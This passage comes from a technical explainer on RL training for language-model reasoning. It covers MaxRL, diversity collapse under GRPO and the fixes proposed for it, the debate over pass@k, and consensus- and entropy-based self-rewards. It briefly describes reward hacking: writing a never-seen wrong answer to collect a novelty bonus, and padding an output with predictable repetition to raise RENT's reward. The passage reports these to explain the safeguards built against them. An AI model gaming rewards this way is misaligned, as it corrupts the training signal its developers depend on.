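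GRPO also gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right. At a pass rate of 0.99, its weight in large groups is again about 10, compared with 1.01 for maximum likelihood. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to GRPO's tendency to reduce the diversity of a model's outputs, but they leave the question open.

### Results and limits of MaxRL

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where the exact likelihood is available for comparison. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely followed ordinary supervised training. Reinforcement learning on the average reward made almost no progress from a low starting accuracy.

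They then trained a network of about 3 million parameters to find paths through a million mazes, none of them repeated. They compared MaxRL with GRPO and RLOO, a simpler algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group from each output's reward and doesn't divide the result. MaxRL with 4 outputs per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.

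When the training data were limited, MaxRL improved more slowly than GRPO and RLOO but eventually did better. On GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter model trained with GRPO or RLOO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook both after about 30 passes and was still improving at 50.

The largest models in the experiments were Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1. For large k, its pass@k exceeded both GRPO's and the untrained model's in seven of eight comparisons. The MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer outputs to find a correct answer as often as the GRPO models did. This reduction assumes a perfect checker when the model is used, which is realistic for computer-checked proofs but not for most questions people ask.

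A later experiment suggests that much of what a model learns from MaxRL is in the sampled outputs. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) reports that maximum-likelihood training on outputs saved from a 1,000-step MaxRL run on mazes reached a pass@1 of 0.238, compared with 0.252 for the original run. Training on outputs from just the last ten steps reached 0.247, but using only those from the final step reached 0.157.

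Like GRPO, MaxRL gets no gradient from a group in which every output is wrong. Chen and colleagues show that in its practical form, the expected update is ∇log p multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. With N = 16 outputs, this factor is nearly 1 at a pass rate of p = 0.5 but only 0.14 at p = 0.01. MaxRL therefore weakens the update most on the hardest questions, which maximum likelihood should emphasise most.

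Their remedy, SERA, gives harder questions more outputs from the same total. If two questions with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.1 share 32 outputs, an even split gives factors of about 1.00 and 0.79. SERA would assign about 5 outputs to the easier question and 27 to the harder one, which makes both factors about 0.94. On the AIME 2025 mathematics test, SERA raised the pass@512 of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by 6.7 points compared with MaxRL. SERA has to estimate each question's pass rate from earlier passes through the data, so it can't help when a question appears only once.

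It is also unclear whether training should get as close to maximum likelihood as possible. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) considers a range of objectives with weight 1/p^γ, where γ = 0 is ordinary reinforcement learning and γ = 1 is maximum likelihood. Zheng argues on theoretical grounds that the best γ depends on the measure of success, how easily each question's pass rate can change, and how noisy the updates are. A large weight on rare successes makes the updates noisier. At a pass rate of 0.01, about 93% of the groups of 16 that contain any correct output contain exactly one, so training reinforces only a single trace, which may have reached the answer by luck.

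Tajwar and colleagues list further limits. Their derivation needs rewards of exactly 0 or 1, so it doesn't directly cover partial credit. They also trained only on outputs from the current version of the model, and they leave multi-turn tasks and the reuse of older outputs to future work.

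## How rewarding correct answers changes diversity

An outcome reward gives every correct trace the same score, however unusual its route to the answer, but training on it still tends to make a model's outputs more alike. The model can lose variety among the traces that reach the correct answer, as when it always subtracts the 20 apples first instead of sometimes adding the 6 first. It can also lose variety among its final answers to questions it hasn't yet solved. This second loss is more serious because the model may stop trying the correct answer, whereas losing a route does no immediate harm if the answer is still right.

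### How equal rewards produce unequal traces

Suppose a model has three possible traces for a question. Trace A is correct and has a probability of 30%, trace B is correct and has 10%, and trace C is wrong and has 60%. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the distance. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution to the combined objective is

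p_new(z) ∝ p_old(z) × exp(r(z)/β)

This multiplies every correct trace by the same factor. If accuracy rises to 99%, A has about 74% and B has about 25%. The ratio is still three to one, so the entropy among correct traces hasn't changed.

Actual training may not reach that solution. Suppose there is no penalty and each trace has its own score, as tokens do. A small step up the gradient of the pass rate p then raises a correct trace's score in proportion to p(z) × (1 − p). A's score rises three times as fast as B's, which widens the gap. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, A has about 95% and B about 4%, even with exact gradients. Both traces get the same reward, but the update is larger for the one the model already writes more often. In a real network, traces share parameters, so the mechanism carries over but these numbers do not.

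Chance in sampling can also favor one correct route over another. Suppose two routes start out equally likely, and a group of eight outputs contains four correct outputs by the first route, two by the second and two wrong ones. Each correct output gets the same advantage, but the first route gets twice as much reinforcement in total, so it will probably appear more often in the next group.

Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated this with 300 possible outputs. Two sets of 20 correct outputs began with equal probability. With groups of 8, 16 or 32 samples, one set became more probable than the other, and the gap was generally larger when the groups were smaller. With unlimited samples, the sets would have stayed equal. In a larger experiment of 900 runs, some with unequal starts, 92.4%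 reached a point where one set was expected to appear less than once per group. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates. The simulation does not include generalisation between outputs, and in a real model such generalisation might help recover a route or cause it to be lost faster.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that a correct trace with a higher starting probability is at least as likely to be reinforced as a rarer one. A trace with a probability of 30% has a 94% chance of appearing at least once in eight outputs, compared with 8% for a trace with a probability of 1%. They also describe a "reinforcement bias", in which a correct trace gains probability in proportion to what it already had. In the three-trace example with the KL penalty, A gains 44 percentage points and B gains 15. But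 their ratio stays at three to one, so in that setting probability concentrates on fewer correct traces because sampling often misses the rarer ones.

### Fewer answers on unsolved questions

Song and colleagues compared training with plain sampling from the same starting model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO on an easy set of 7,500 MATH questions and a medium set of 3,840 questions from DAPO. During training, a model writes several outputs per question on each pass through the data. The researchers drew the same number of outputs from the untrained model and compared how many questions each model had solved at least once and how many distinct answers it had given.

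The models in training solved more questions at first, but they slowed down, and the untrained model eventually overtook them. The models in training also gave fewer distinct answers, even on questions where every answer so far had been wrong.

The result for unsolved questions is surprising because GRPO gets no reward signal from a group without a correct output. If each question had its own parameters, training would not change how the model answers unsolved questions. But all questions share one network, and Song and colleagues conclude that when the model concentrates on one answer to solved questions, its answers to unsolved questions also become less diverse. They call this the transfer of diversity degradation. The comparison is slightly uneven because the two models' sets of unsolved questions were not identical.

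### Rewarding rare answers

Song and colleagues tried to counter the loss with a bonus for answers that the model had rarely given. If it has given answer a to a question N(a) times so far, the bonus is

b(a) = min(1, 1/√N(a))

An answer that has occurred four times gets a bonus of 0.5, and one that has occurred 100 times gets 0.1. The program multiplies the bonus by 0.1 or 0.2 and adds the result to the output's advantage. Keeping these counts is practical because each question has fewer than 50 distinct answers on average.

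A model could easily get the bonus without changing its reasoning. It could work the cafeteria problem as usual, reach 9, and then write 31 because it had never given that answer before. To prevent this, the researchers mask the answer tokens in the update. This leaves only the reasoning term of the gradient, so the model can learn to earn more bonuses only by writing traces that lead to different answers.

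With this bonus alone, the models solved more questions during training, but test results clearly improved only for Llama on the easy set. Such bonuses were designed for problems with uncertain rewards, where an option that has failed a few times may still turn out to be good. A checker's verdict on an answer doesn't change, so once an answer such as 17 has failed, the model has nothing more to learn about it, but the bonus still rewards it. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers harm performance on new questions.

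They therefore tested versions that can also penalise an answer. One subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive signal until its fourth occurrence and a negative one afterwards. Another penalises only repeats within the current group. In the earlier group of eight answers (42, 42, 17, 17, 17, 9, 5 and 3), each 17 matches two others and gets −2/8, each 42 gets −1/8, and the rest get 0.

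The table gives pass@1 and pass@32 in percent at the end of training, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems and three runs.

| Model and training set | GRPO | Bonus alone | Bonus minus a constant | Penalty for repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easy | 21.5 / 39.5 | 23.3 / 42.5 | 22.8 / 41.7 | 23.8 / 42.6 |
| Llama, medium | 19.6 / 36.2 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 22.7 / 41.0 |
| Qwen, easy | 38.1 / 59.3 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 38.2 / 61.0 |
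| Qwen, medium | 39.9 / 58.0 | 39.2 / 58.0 | 41.9 / 58.9 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The penalty for repeats gave the best final pass@32 in all four settings. Much of this advantage came from slowing a decline late in training. For Llama on the medium set, GRPO's pass@32 fell from 47.4% at its best checkpoint to 36.2% at the end. At their best checkpoints, GRPO and the repeat penalty were within half a point of each other on pass@32 in every setting, so stopping GRPO earlier would have achieved about the same result. The pass@1 gains from the bonus minus a constant were more robust, and were still 1.0 to 2.5 points at the best checkpoints.

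As the researchers intended, the repeat penalty increased the average number of distinct answers to unsolved questions, from 4.8 in a batch of eight outputs with GRPO to 5.4, while the number for solved questions stayed at 2.3. The researchers also trained Llama on 996 questions that it had failed in all 512 attempts. The bonus and the penalty helped it solve more of them, but training on this set did not meaningfully improve test results with any method.

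Song and colleagues also analysed a simplified problem with K traces and a much smaller number m of answers. If learning about one trace gives no information about any other, having fewer answers doesn't help, and in the worst case the number of traces a method must try grows with K. If finding an answer once reveals every trace that leads to it, the reward lost over T attempts grows only as √(m T log T). An answer-level bonus therefore depends on the network generalising between traces with the same answer.

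### Answer entropy before and after training

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (May 2025), Kim, Shrestha and colleagues directly measured the loss of answer diversity in two small Qwen2.5 models after RLVR training on MATH. They sampled 256 outputs per question from each model before and after training, grouped the outputs by final answer and calculated the entropy of the groups. Average answer entropy fell noticeably at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model had never or almost never solved.

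Answer entropy has to fall on easy questions as accuracy approaches 100%. On questions the model still gets wrong, lower entropy means it repeats the same wrong answers more often. This agrees with the transfer that Song and colleagues found in different models with a different method.

The same outputs show the effects on accuracy and voting on MATH-500.

| Model | Single output | Vote over 256 | At least one of 256 correct |
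|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, base | 60.6% | 72.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, after RLVR | 74.2% | 80.8% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 54.9% | 76.5% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after RLVR | 63.6% | 79.5% | 95.8% |

Training raised the accuracy of single outputs far more than the accuracy of votes. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gain from voting over a single output shrank from 11.4 points to 6.6. Pass@256 hardly changed. One effect of RLVR is to make a single output more like the winner of a vote among the base model's outputs.

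Kim and colleagues argue that training makes models worse at the hardest questions, but the losses they report are roughly what chance would produce. Of the 18 test questions that the smaller base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, the trained model never solved three (16.7%). An unchanged model with a true pass rate of 2/256 would have a 13% chance of failing all 256 new attempts, and the average across rates of one to four in 256 is about 14%. The experiment is better evidence that training barely helps on such questions than that it hurts performance. On the training set, questions with one to four successes gained only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 36.6 for those with 65 to 128.

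### The dispute over the base model's reach

In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared pass@k at large k before and after RLVR to test whether the training lets a model solve problems that its base model couldn't. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that standard RLVR often improved pass@1 but did not improve, and sometimes reduced, pass@k at large k. On this view, training mainly moves probability among solutions that the base model could already write.

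Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions, as an example from Kim and colleagues shows. One model has pass rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003 on three questions, and another has 0.5 on all of them. The first model has the higher average pass@1, at 60.1% against 50%, but its average pass@256 is only 84.5%, while the second model's is practically 100%. A model that improves a lot on two questions but almost stops solving the third can therefore score higher with one attempt per question and lower with 256.

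*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives further evidence that RL mainly draws out existing ability. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using greedy decoding, answered incorrectly before RL but correctly afterward. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts, but its average pass rate on them was already 23.5%, so they were a weak test of whether training can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. The study attributes most of the effect of short training to formatting and concludes that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

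Kim and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct outputs, which raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training it on correct outputs from the RLVR version raised it to 74.2%, nearly the RLVR version's own 74.8%. The RLVR version's correct outputs weren't noticeably longer than the base model's, and they contained fewer words such as "wait". Kim and colleagues infer that RLVR produced good responses that were absent from the base model's outputs. The experiment shows that the two sets of correct outputs differ in quality, but the better ones might have been rare in the base model rather than absent.

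Another reply is that the limit comes from the training procedure. The curriculum study agrees that standard RLVR cannot learn from a problem on which every output fails, but argues that training can go beyond the base model if it adds outside structure to make the reward informative. Models trained with MaxRL had a higher pass@k at large k than the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons. Training on a stronger model's outputs can also help. In Kim and colleagues' test on AIME 2025, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached a pass@256 of 70.0%, compared with 56.7% for its base model. The base model's score stayed at 56.7% with 512 attempts.

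Part of the disagreement is about what "could reach" means. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in theory it can reach any answer. Failing 256 times shows only that the model's pass rate is probably below about 1.2%. If training raises a pass rate from 0.1% to 30%, someone who can draw thousands of outputs will say that the solution was already there, while someone who can draw only ten will say that the model has learned to solve the problem. Pass@k also counts correct answers that a model reaches by luck. The evidence supports the claim that standard RLVR on small models often brings little or no gain at large k, but it doesn't establish a ceiling for reinforcement learning in general.

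### Raising token entropy

The oldest remedy for lost diversity is an entropy bonus, which adds the model's average uncertainty about the next token to the training objective. It spreads probability over tokens whether or not they lead to a correct answer.

*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) argues that entropy bonuses become harmful in long traces. The gradient of the entropy multiplies the change in each token's probability p by −(1 + log p), which is about 13 for a token with a probability of one in a million. A vocabulary contains many such tokens, and raising all their probabilities pushes the model towards choosing at random, though the actual update also depends on the network and the optimiser. Longer traces are more likely to contain a nonsensical token. If a bonus adds a 0.1% chance of one at each position, it affects about 10% of traces with 100 tokens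 and over 99% of traces with 5,000.

Gai and colleagues found that the effect of a bonus depends on the task. Their bonus, which favours traces that were unlikely under the base model, improved results on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, but worsened them on MATH-500. A penalty on entropy had the opposite effects. They attribute the difference to the number of correct solutions per problem. Countdown problems have many, which makes variety worth some loss of correctness.

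Several studies from late 2026 found that higher entropy often did not improve reasoning. In October, Li, Galhotra and Cardie reported that training methods with much higher diversity scores than GRPO often led to worse reasoning. A half-billion-parameter model trained with an entropy-based bonus scored 0.99 on a measure of variety in its equations, compared with 0.44 for GRPO, but its average pass@1 was 5.3%, compared with 24.8% for GRPO. The same bonus did not lower the pass@1 of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was 38.5%, compared with 37.9% for GRPO.

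*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) concluded from training runs with Qwen2.5-3B that higher overall entropy is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for better results. Clip-Cov, a method for controlling entropy, ended with some of the lowest entropy and some of the highest accuracy. A related method, KL-Cov, kept more entropy late in training but did not reach the best accuracy. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that entropy rose sharply whenever training collapsed, across several models and datasets, so a sharp rise can be a sign of failure.

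*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compared two training methods on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. One method left the model with higher token entropy and a higher pass@16. Raising the other model's sampling temperature from 0.6 to 0.64 made the entropies equal, but it changed that model's pass@k by at most 0.7 points and led to no additional solved tasks. The useful variety came from the commands the better model had learned to consider, which extra randomness couldn't supply.

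### Spreading probability over correct traces

VEPO, the training method of Fu and colleagues, adds effective entropy, which counts only correct traces, to the GRPO objective. The gradient of the added term is the average of

r(z) × (−1 − log p(z)) × ∇log p(z)

A wrong trace has r(z) = 0, so its weight is zero. If two correct traces have log-probabilities of −100 and −200, their weights are 99 and 199, so the less probable one is reinforced about twice as strongly. The weight would be negative for a trace with a probability above 1/e, or about 37%, but long traces never have probabilities near that. Longer traces usually have lower probabilities, so VEPO also favours longer correct traces as a side effect.

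Fu and colleagues trained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In three paired runs at each size, VEPO's average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 1.9 to 2.4 points higher than GRPO's. An ordinary entropy bonus also kept token entropy above GRPO's, but its early benefit faded. Pass@32 results on individual benchmarks were mixed.

The number of different strategies among correct MATH-500 traces is more direct evidence of variety. The version trained with VEPO used an average of 0.37 more strategies per problem than the one trained with GRPO (95% interval from 0.24 to 0.50). The number of correct traces was equal, so higher accuracy can't explain the difference. The difference is small, about one extra strategy for every three problems.

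Gai and colleagues also treat correct and wrong traces separately. Their method, differential smoothing, rewards correct traces more when they have low probability and can apply an entropy penalty to wrong ones. They report that it improves both pass@1 and pass@k, by up to 6.7% on AIME 2024.

### Replaying old solutions

VEPO can reinforce a rare trace only if the model still writes it during training. TAR, the remedy that Li, Galhotra and Cardie propose, instead stores solutions written before training. The base model writes 128 outputs for each problem, and a program keeps up to three correct ones that differ as much as possible in meaning, as measured by a text-comparison model.

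During training, the program checks whether a stored solution has become less likely than it was under the base model. If its log-probability has dropped by an average of b nats per token, the program retrains on it with weight 1 − exp(−b), or zero if there was no drop. A drop of 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.10, and a drop of 1 gives about 0.63. Within each solution, it concentrates on the tokens that became less likely.

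For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the measure of variety in equations was 0.48 before training, 0.40 after GRPO and 0.43 after TAR. Replay therefore recovered part of the loss, and accuracy was also higher than with GRPO. Replaying every stored solution at full strength raised the measure to 0.48, but pass@1 was only 38.5%, compared with 41.2% for TAR, because the model barely moved away from its starting point, which evidently also preserved its diversity.

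The researchers also counted how many old solutions each method had "forgotten", meaning their probability had fallen at least tenfold. TAR forgot at most 4%, while GRPO forgot far more. Small changes can add up to a tenfold fall, since a 300-token solution becomes ten times less likely if the probability of each token drops by an average of less than 1%. TAR also can't preserve a route that the base model didn't write in its 128 attempts.

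### Matching a target distribution

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute the loss of diversity to the direction in which training measures the model's divergence from a target distribution. Suppose the target puts 50% on each of two good solutions, and the model puts 99% on one and 1% on the other. The reverse KL divergence, which averages the log-ratio over the model's own outputs, is 0.64 nats. The forward divergence, which averages over the target, is 1.61 nats. If the model drops the second solution, the reverse divergence rises only to 0.69 nats, while the forward divergence becomes infinite. Minimising the forward divergence therefore penalises a missing solution far more.

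A program can't sample from the target over all possible traces, so their method, DMPO, applies the idea within each group of sampled outputs. It assigns each output a target share proportional to exp(reward/α), where α controls how strongly the target favours high rewards, and trains the model to bring its relative probabilities for the outputs closer to those shares. Correct outputs with equal rewards get equal shares. The researchers tested DMPO on combinatorial problems such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. On text problems, solution quality was 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On problems with images, it was 43.1%, compared with 38.4%. Accuracy on mathematics rose by 2.0%.

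These results support DMPO as a method more than they support the claim that reverse KL causes the loss of diversity. Both divergences are zero when the model matches the target exactly, so reverse KL alone doesn't force a model to abandon a solution. With a reward of 0 or 1, all correct traces also tie for the highest reward, so the objective doesn't favor any of them. Limited samples and repeated updates are still needed to explain why one becomes dominant. Like VEPO, DMPO can't restore a solution that no longer appears in any group.

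In *Back to Basics*, Li, Goncharova and colleagues (2026) tested their method, ProGRPO, alongside FlowRL, an earlier method that matches outputs to rewards. ProGRPO lowers the advantage of outputs that the model wrote with high confidence, judged by the 20% of tokens where it was least certain. The table compares each remedy with GRPO from the same study. Each pair of figures is average pass@1 and pass@k in percent, with k = 8 for TAR and 32 for the others.

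| Method | What it diversifies | Model | GRPO | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Tokens | Distilled DeepSeek 7B | 58.9 / 77.2 | 59.2 / 76.9 |
| Penalty for repeats | Final answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.9 / 58.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |
| VEPO | Correct traces | Distilled DeepSeek 7B | 58.9 / 77.2 | 61.1 / 78.5 |
| TAR | Stored correct traces | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.9 / 60.2 | 41.2 / 61.1 |
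| FlowRL | Traces, in proportion to reward | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6 / 54.7 | 35.3 / 61.0 |
| ProGRPO | Less confident traces | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6 / 54.7 | 43.3 / 68.5 |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different training data and benchmarks. FlowRL shows the clearest trade-off, with a lower pass@1 but a higher pass@32. For the other methods, pass@k may have risen partly because single outputs improved. ProGRPO's gain is the largest, but GRPO did unusually badly in that comparison. Its pass@32 was 54.7%, lower than the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's 57.1%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO's pass@32 was 63.1%, almost the same as the untrained model's 62.9%, and ProGRPO reached 72.2%.

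## Training on the model's own agreement

A checker needs a reference answer, and many questions don't have one, sometimes because nobody has solved them and sometimes because labeling thousands of them would cost too much. In 2025, several groups trained models without reference answers by rewarding certainty instead of correctness. Unlike majority voting, which only uses agreement to choose an answer, training on agreement changes the model. When the majority is wrong, the model becomes more likely to make the same mistake again.

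### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of the benchmark itself, without their answers. The model writes 64 outputs for each question, and a program takes the most common final answer as the label. Outputs that match the label get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the 64. The program chooses the label again from new outputs each time a question comes up, so the label can change as the model does.

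Suppose eight outputs give the answer 42 five times, 40 twice and 44 once. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each 42 gets an advantage of +0.77 and the other three outputs get −1.29. If 42 is correct, a checker with the reference answer would have given the same rewards, and the update is the same as in ordinary RLVR. If 40 is correct, a checker's rewards would have produced advantages of +1.73 for the two 40s and −0.58 for everything else. The majority reward instead makes the two correct outputs less likely and the five 42s more likely.

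The effect builds up over repeated updates. The table assumes that each round doubles the odds of 42 against the other answers.

| Rounds | 42 | 40 | 44 | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 1.30 bits |
| 1 | 76.9% | 15.4% | 7.7% | 0.99 bits |
| 2 | 87.0% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.68 bits |
| 5 | 98.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.15 bits |

If 42 is correct, the pass rate rises from 62.5% to 98.2%. If 40 is correct, it falls from 25% to 1.2%.

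Zuo and colleagues trained separately on each of four benchmarks. The table gives pass@1 in percent before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
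| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter model improved almost as much on MATH-500 as it did when trained on the same questions with their reference answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had already received reasoning training, improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024.

The gains on AIME are surprising because Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial vote gave the correct label for only 37% of the questions. But Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were right. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them differed from the wrong label and correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

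The 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose the correct answer is 42, and eight outputs give 17 twice and six other wrong answers once each. Six of the eight rewards are right, because those six wrong answers get 0. But the two 17s get 1, and they are the only outputs with a positive advantage (+1.73). A checker would have given all eight outputs 0, which would have left the model unchanged.

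### Rewarding large clusters of answers

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, gave smaller groups of answers partial credit. Their method, EMPO, samples 7 outputs for each mathematics question and 12 for each question in other subjects. It groups outputs whose final answers mean the same thing, even if their reasoning traces differ, and rewards each output with its group's share of the sample. A program compares mathematics answers using text patterns, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model judges whether two answers in words are equivalent.

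With the same eight answers, EMPO gives a reward of 0.625 to each 42, 0.25 to each 40 and 0.125 to the 44. The advantages are +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68 respectively, so training makes both 40 and 44 less likely, but the push against each 40 is weaker. If the answers split four against four, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing, whereas TTRL would pick one of the two answers as the label.

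With many samples, the average reward approaches Σ p(a)², the probability that two outputs agree. This is highest when one answer has all the probability, which is also when answer entropy is zero. Maximizing agreement isn't identical to minimizing entropy, since following the entropy gradient exactly would require log p(a) as the reward. EMPO also skips questions whose answer entropy is very high, because the leading answer is unreliable, or very low, because more training risks overconfidence.

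Zhang and colleagues trained on 20,000 mathematics questions, or 18,000 from other subjects, and tested on separate benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | Before training | Five worked examples in the prompt | EMPO | GRPO with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, five mathematics benchmarks | 28.1 | not reported | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five mathematics benchmarks | 30.7 | not reported | 48.1 | 46.8 |
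| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

EMPO performed as well as training with reference answers on mathematics and nearly as well on MMLU-Pro. But worked examples in the prompt produced most of the MMLU-Pro gain without any training. They raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 14.7 points, compared with 18 for EMPO, and helped the smallest model slightly more than EMPO did.

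### Rewarding low token entropy

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RENT, a method that rewards each output with the negative of its average token entropy. The model writes five outputs per question, but RENT doesn't compare their answers. No program has to extract an answer, so the method can also be used for long free-form text. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of entropy minimisation in the post-training of language models.

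Suppose two outputs both answer 42, with average token entropies of 0.2 and 0.3 nats. TTRL and EMPO would reward them equally, while RENT would give the first a higher reward, even if its answer were 40. RENT's reward depends on the whole text, so any effect on the spread of final answers is indirect.

| Method | What earns a high reward | Answer entropy | Trace entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Matching the most common answer | Lowers it directly | May lower it as a side effect |
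| EMPO | Belonging to a large answer cluster | Lowers it directly | May lower it as a side effect |
| RENT | Low average token entropy | Usually lowers it indirectly | Usually lowers it |

RENT can fail to lower trace entropy because it rewards low average entropy per token. If a 100-token output averages 0.3 nats per token, its token entropies add up to 30 nats. Adding 200 tokens of predictable repetition cuts the average to 0.1 nats and raises the reward, but the sum is still 30 nats.

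Prabhudesai and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained on the test questions except for GSM8K, which has its own training set. The self-certainty reward in the table comes from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average |
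|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Correct answer format | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Majority answer (TTRL) | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Self-certainty | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Low token entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

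Random rewards and a reward for putting the answer in the right format each produced about a third of RENT's average gain. The rest of the gain is better evidence that confidence is a useful signal. RENT's lead over TTRL comes entirely from AIME, which has only 30 problems. Without AIME, the two methods' averages are practically the same.

Confidence near the end of an output predicted accuracy best, but confidence in the answer tokens alone predicted it poorly. This agrees with Bahuguna's finding that the margin at the answer token is large for both right and wrong answers.

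### Sharpening what the model already favours

None of these rewards contains outside information about which answer is right. The simplest explanation for the gains is sharpening, in which the model gives its favoured answers more often. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the limit of this process for the majority reward. As with labelled rewards, the best response under a KL penalty raises all rewarded traces by the same factor. If the majority answer never changes and the rounds continue, each trace that leads to it ends up with probability

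p_final(z) = p_start(z) / p_start(majority answer)

and all other traces end up with zero. A single output is then exactly as accurate as a vote by the starting model.

Real training can exceed this limit because all the questions share one network. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy after TTRL was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote over 16 outputs. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a loop in which a better model produces better labels, which then improve the model further.

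Before training, this model was probably losing many points by failing to stop or to format its answer, and part of the gain may come from fixing those failures. It got 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 36.3% on the middle level, which is odd if the difficulty of the mathematics was the main obstacle. Its outputs on the easiest level averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training on that level, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%. Kim and colleagues measured 60.6% on MATH-500 for the same untrained model, almost twice the 32.7% that Zuo and colleagues started from.

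He et al. looked for sharpening on individual questions by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with a reward for outputs to which the model assigned high probability. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training mostly made the model more confident in its original answer.

In another experiment, they chose 32 training questions on which the model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps of training with the majority reward, none of the labels was right, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. The model can't have improved by learning correct answers to the training questions. He and colleagues argue that becoming more decisive helps on any new question where the model already leans towards the correct answer. Better formatting could also have contributed.

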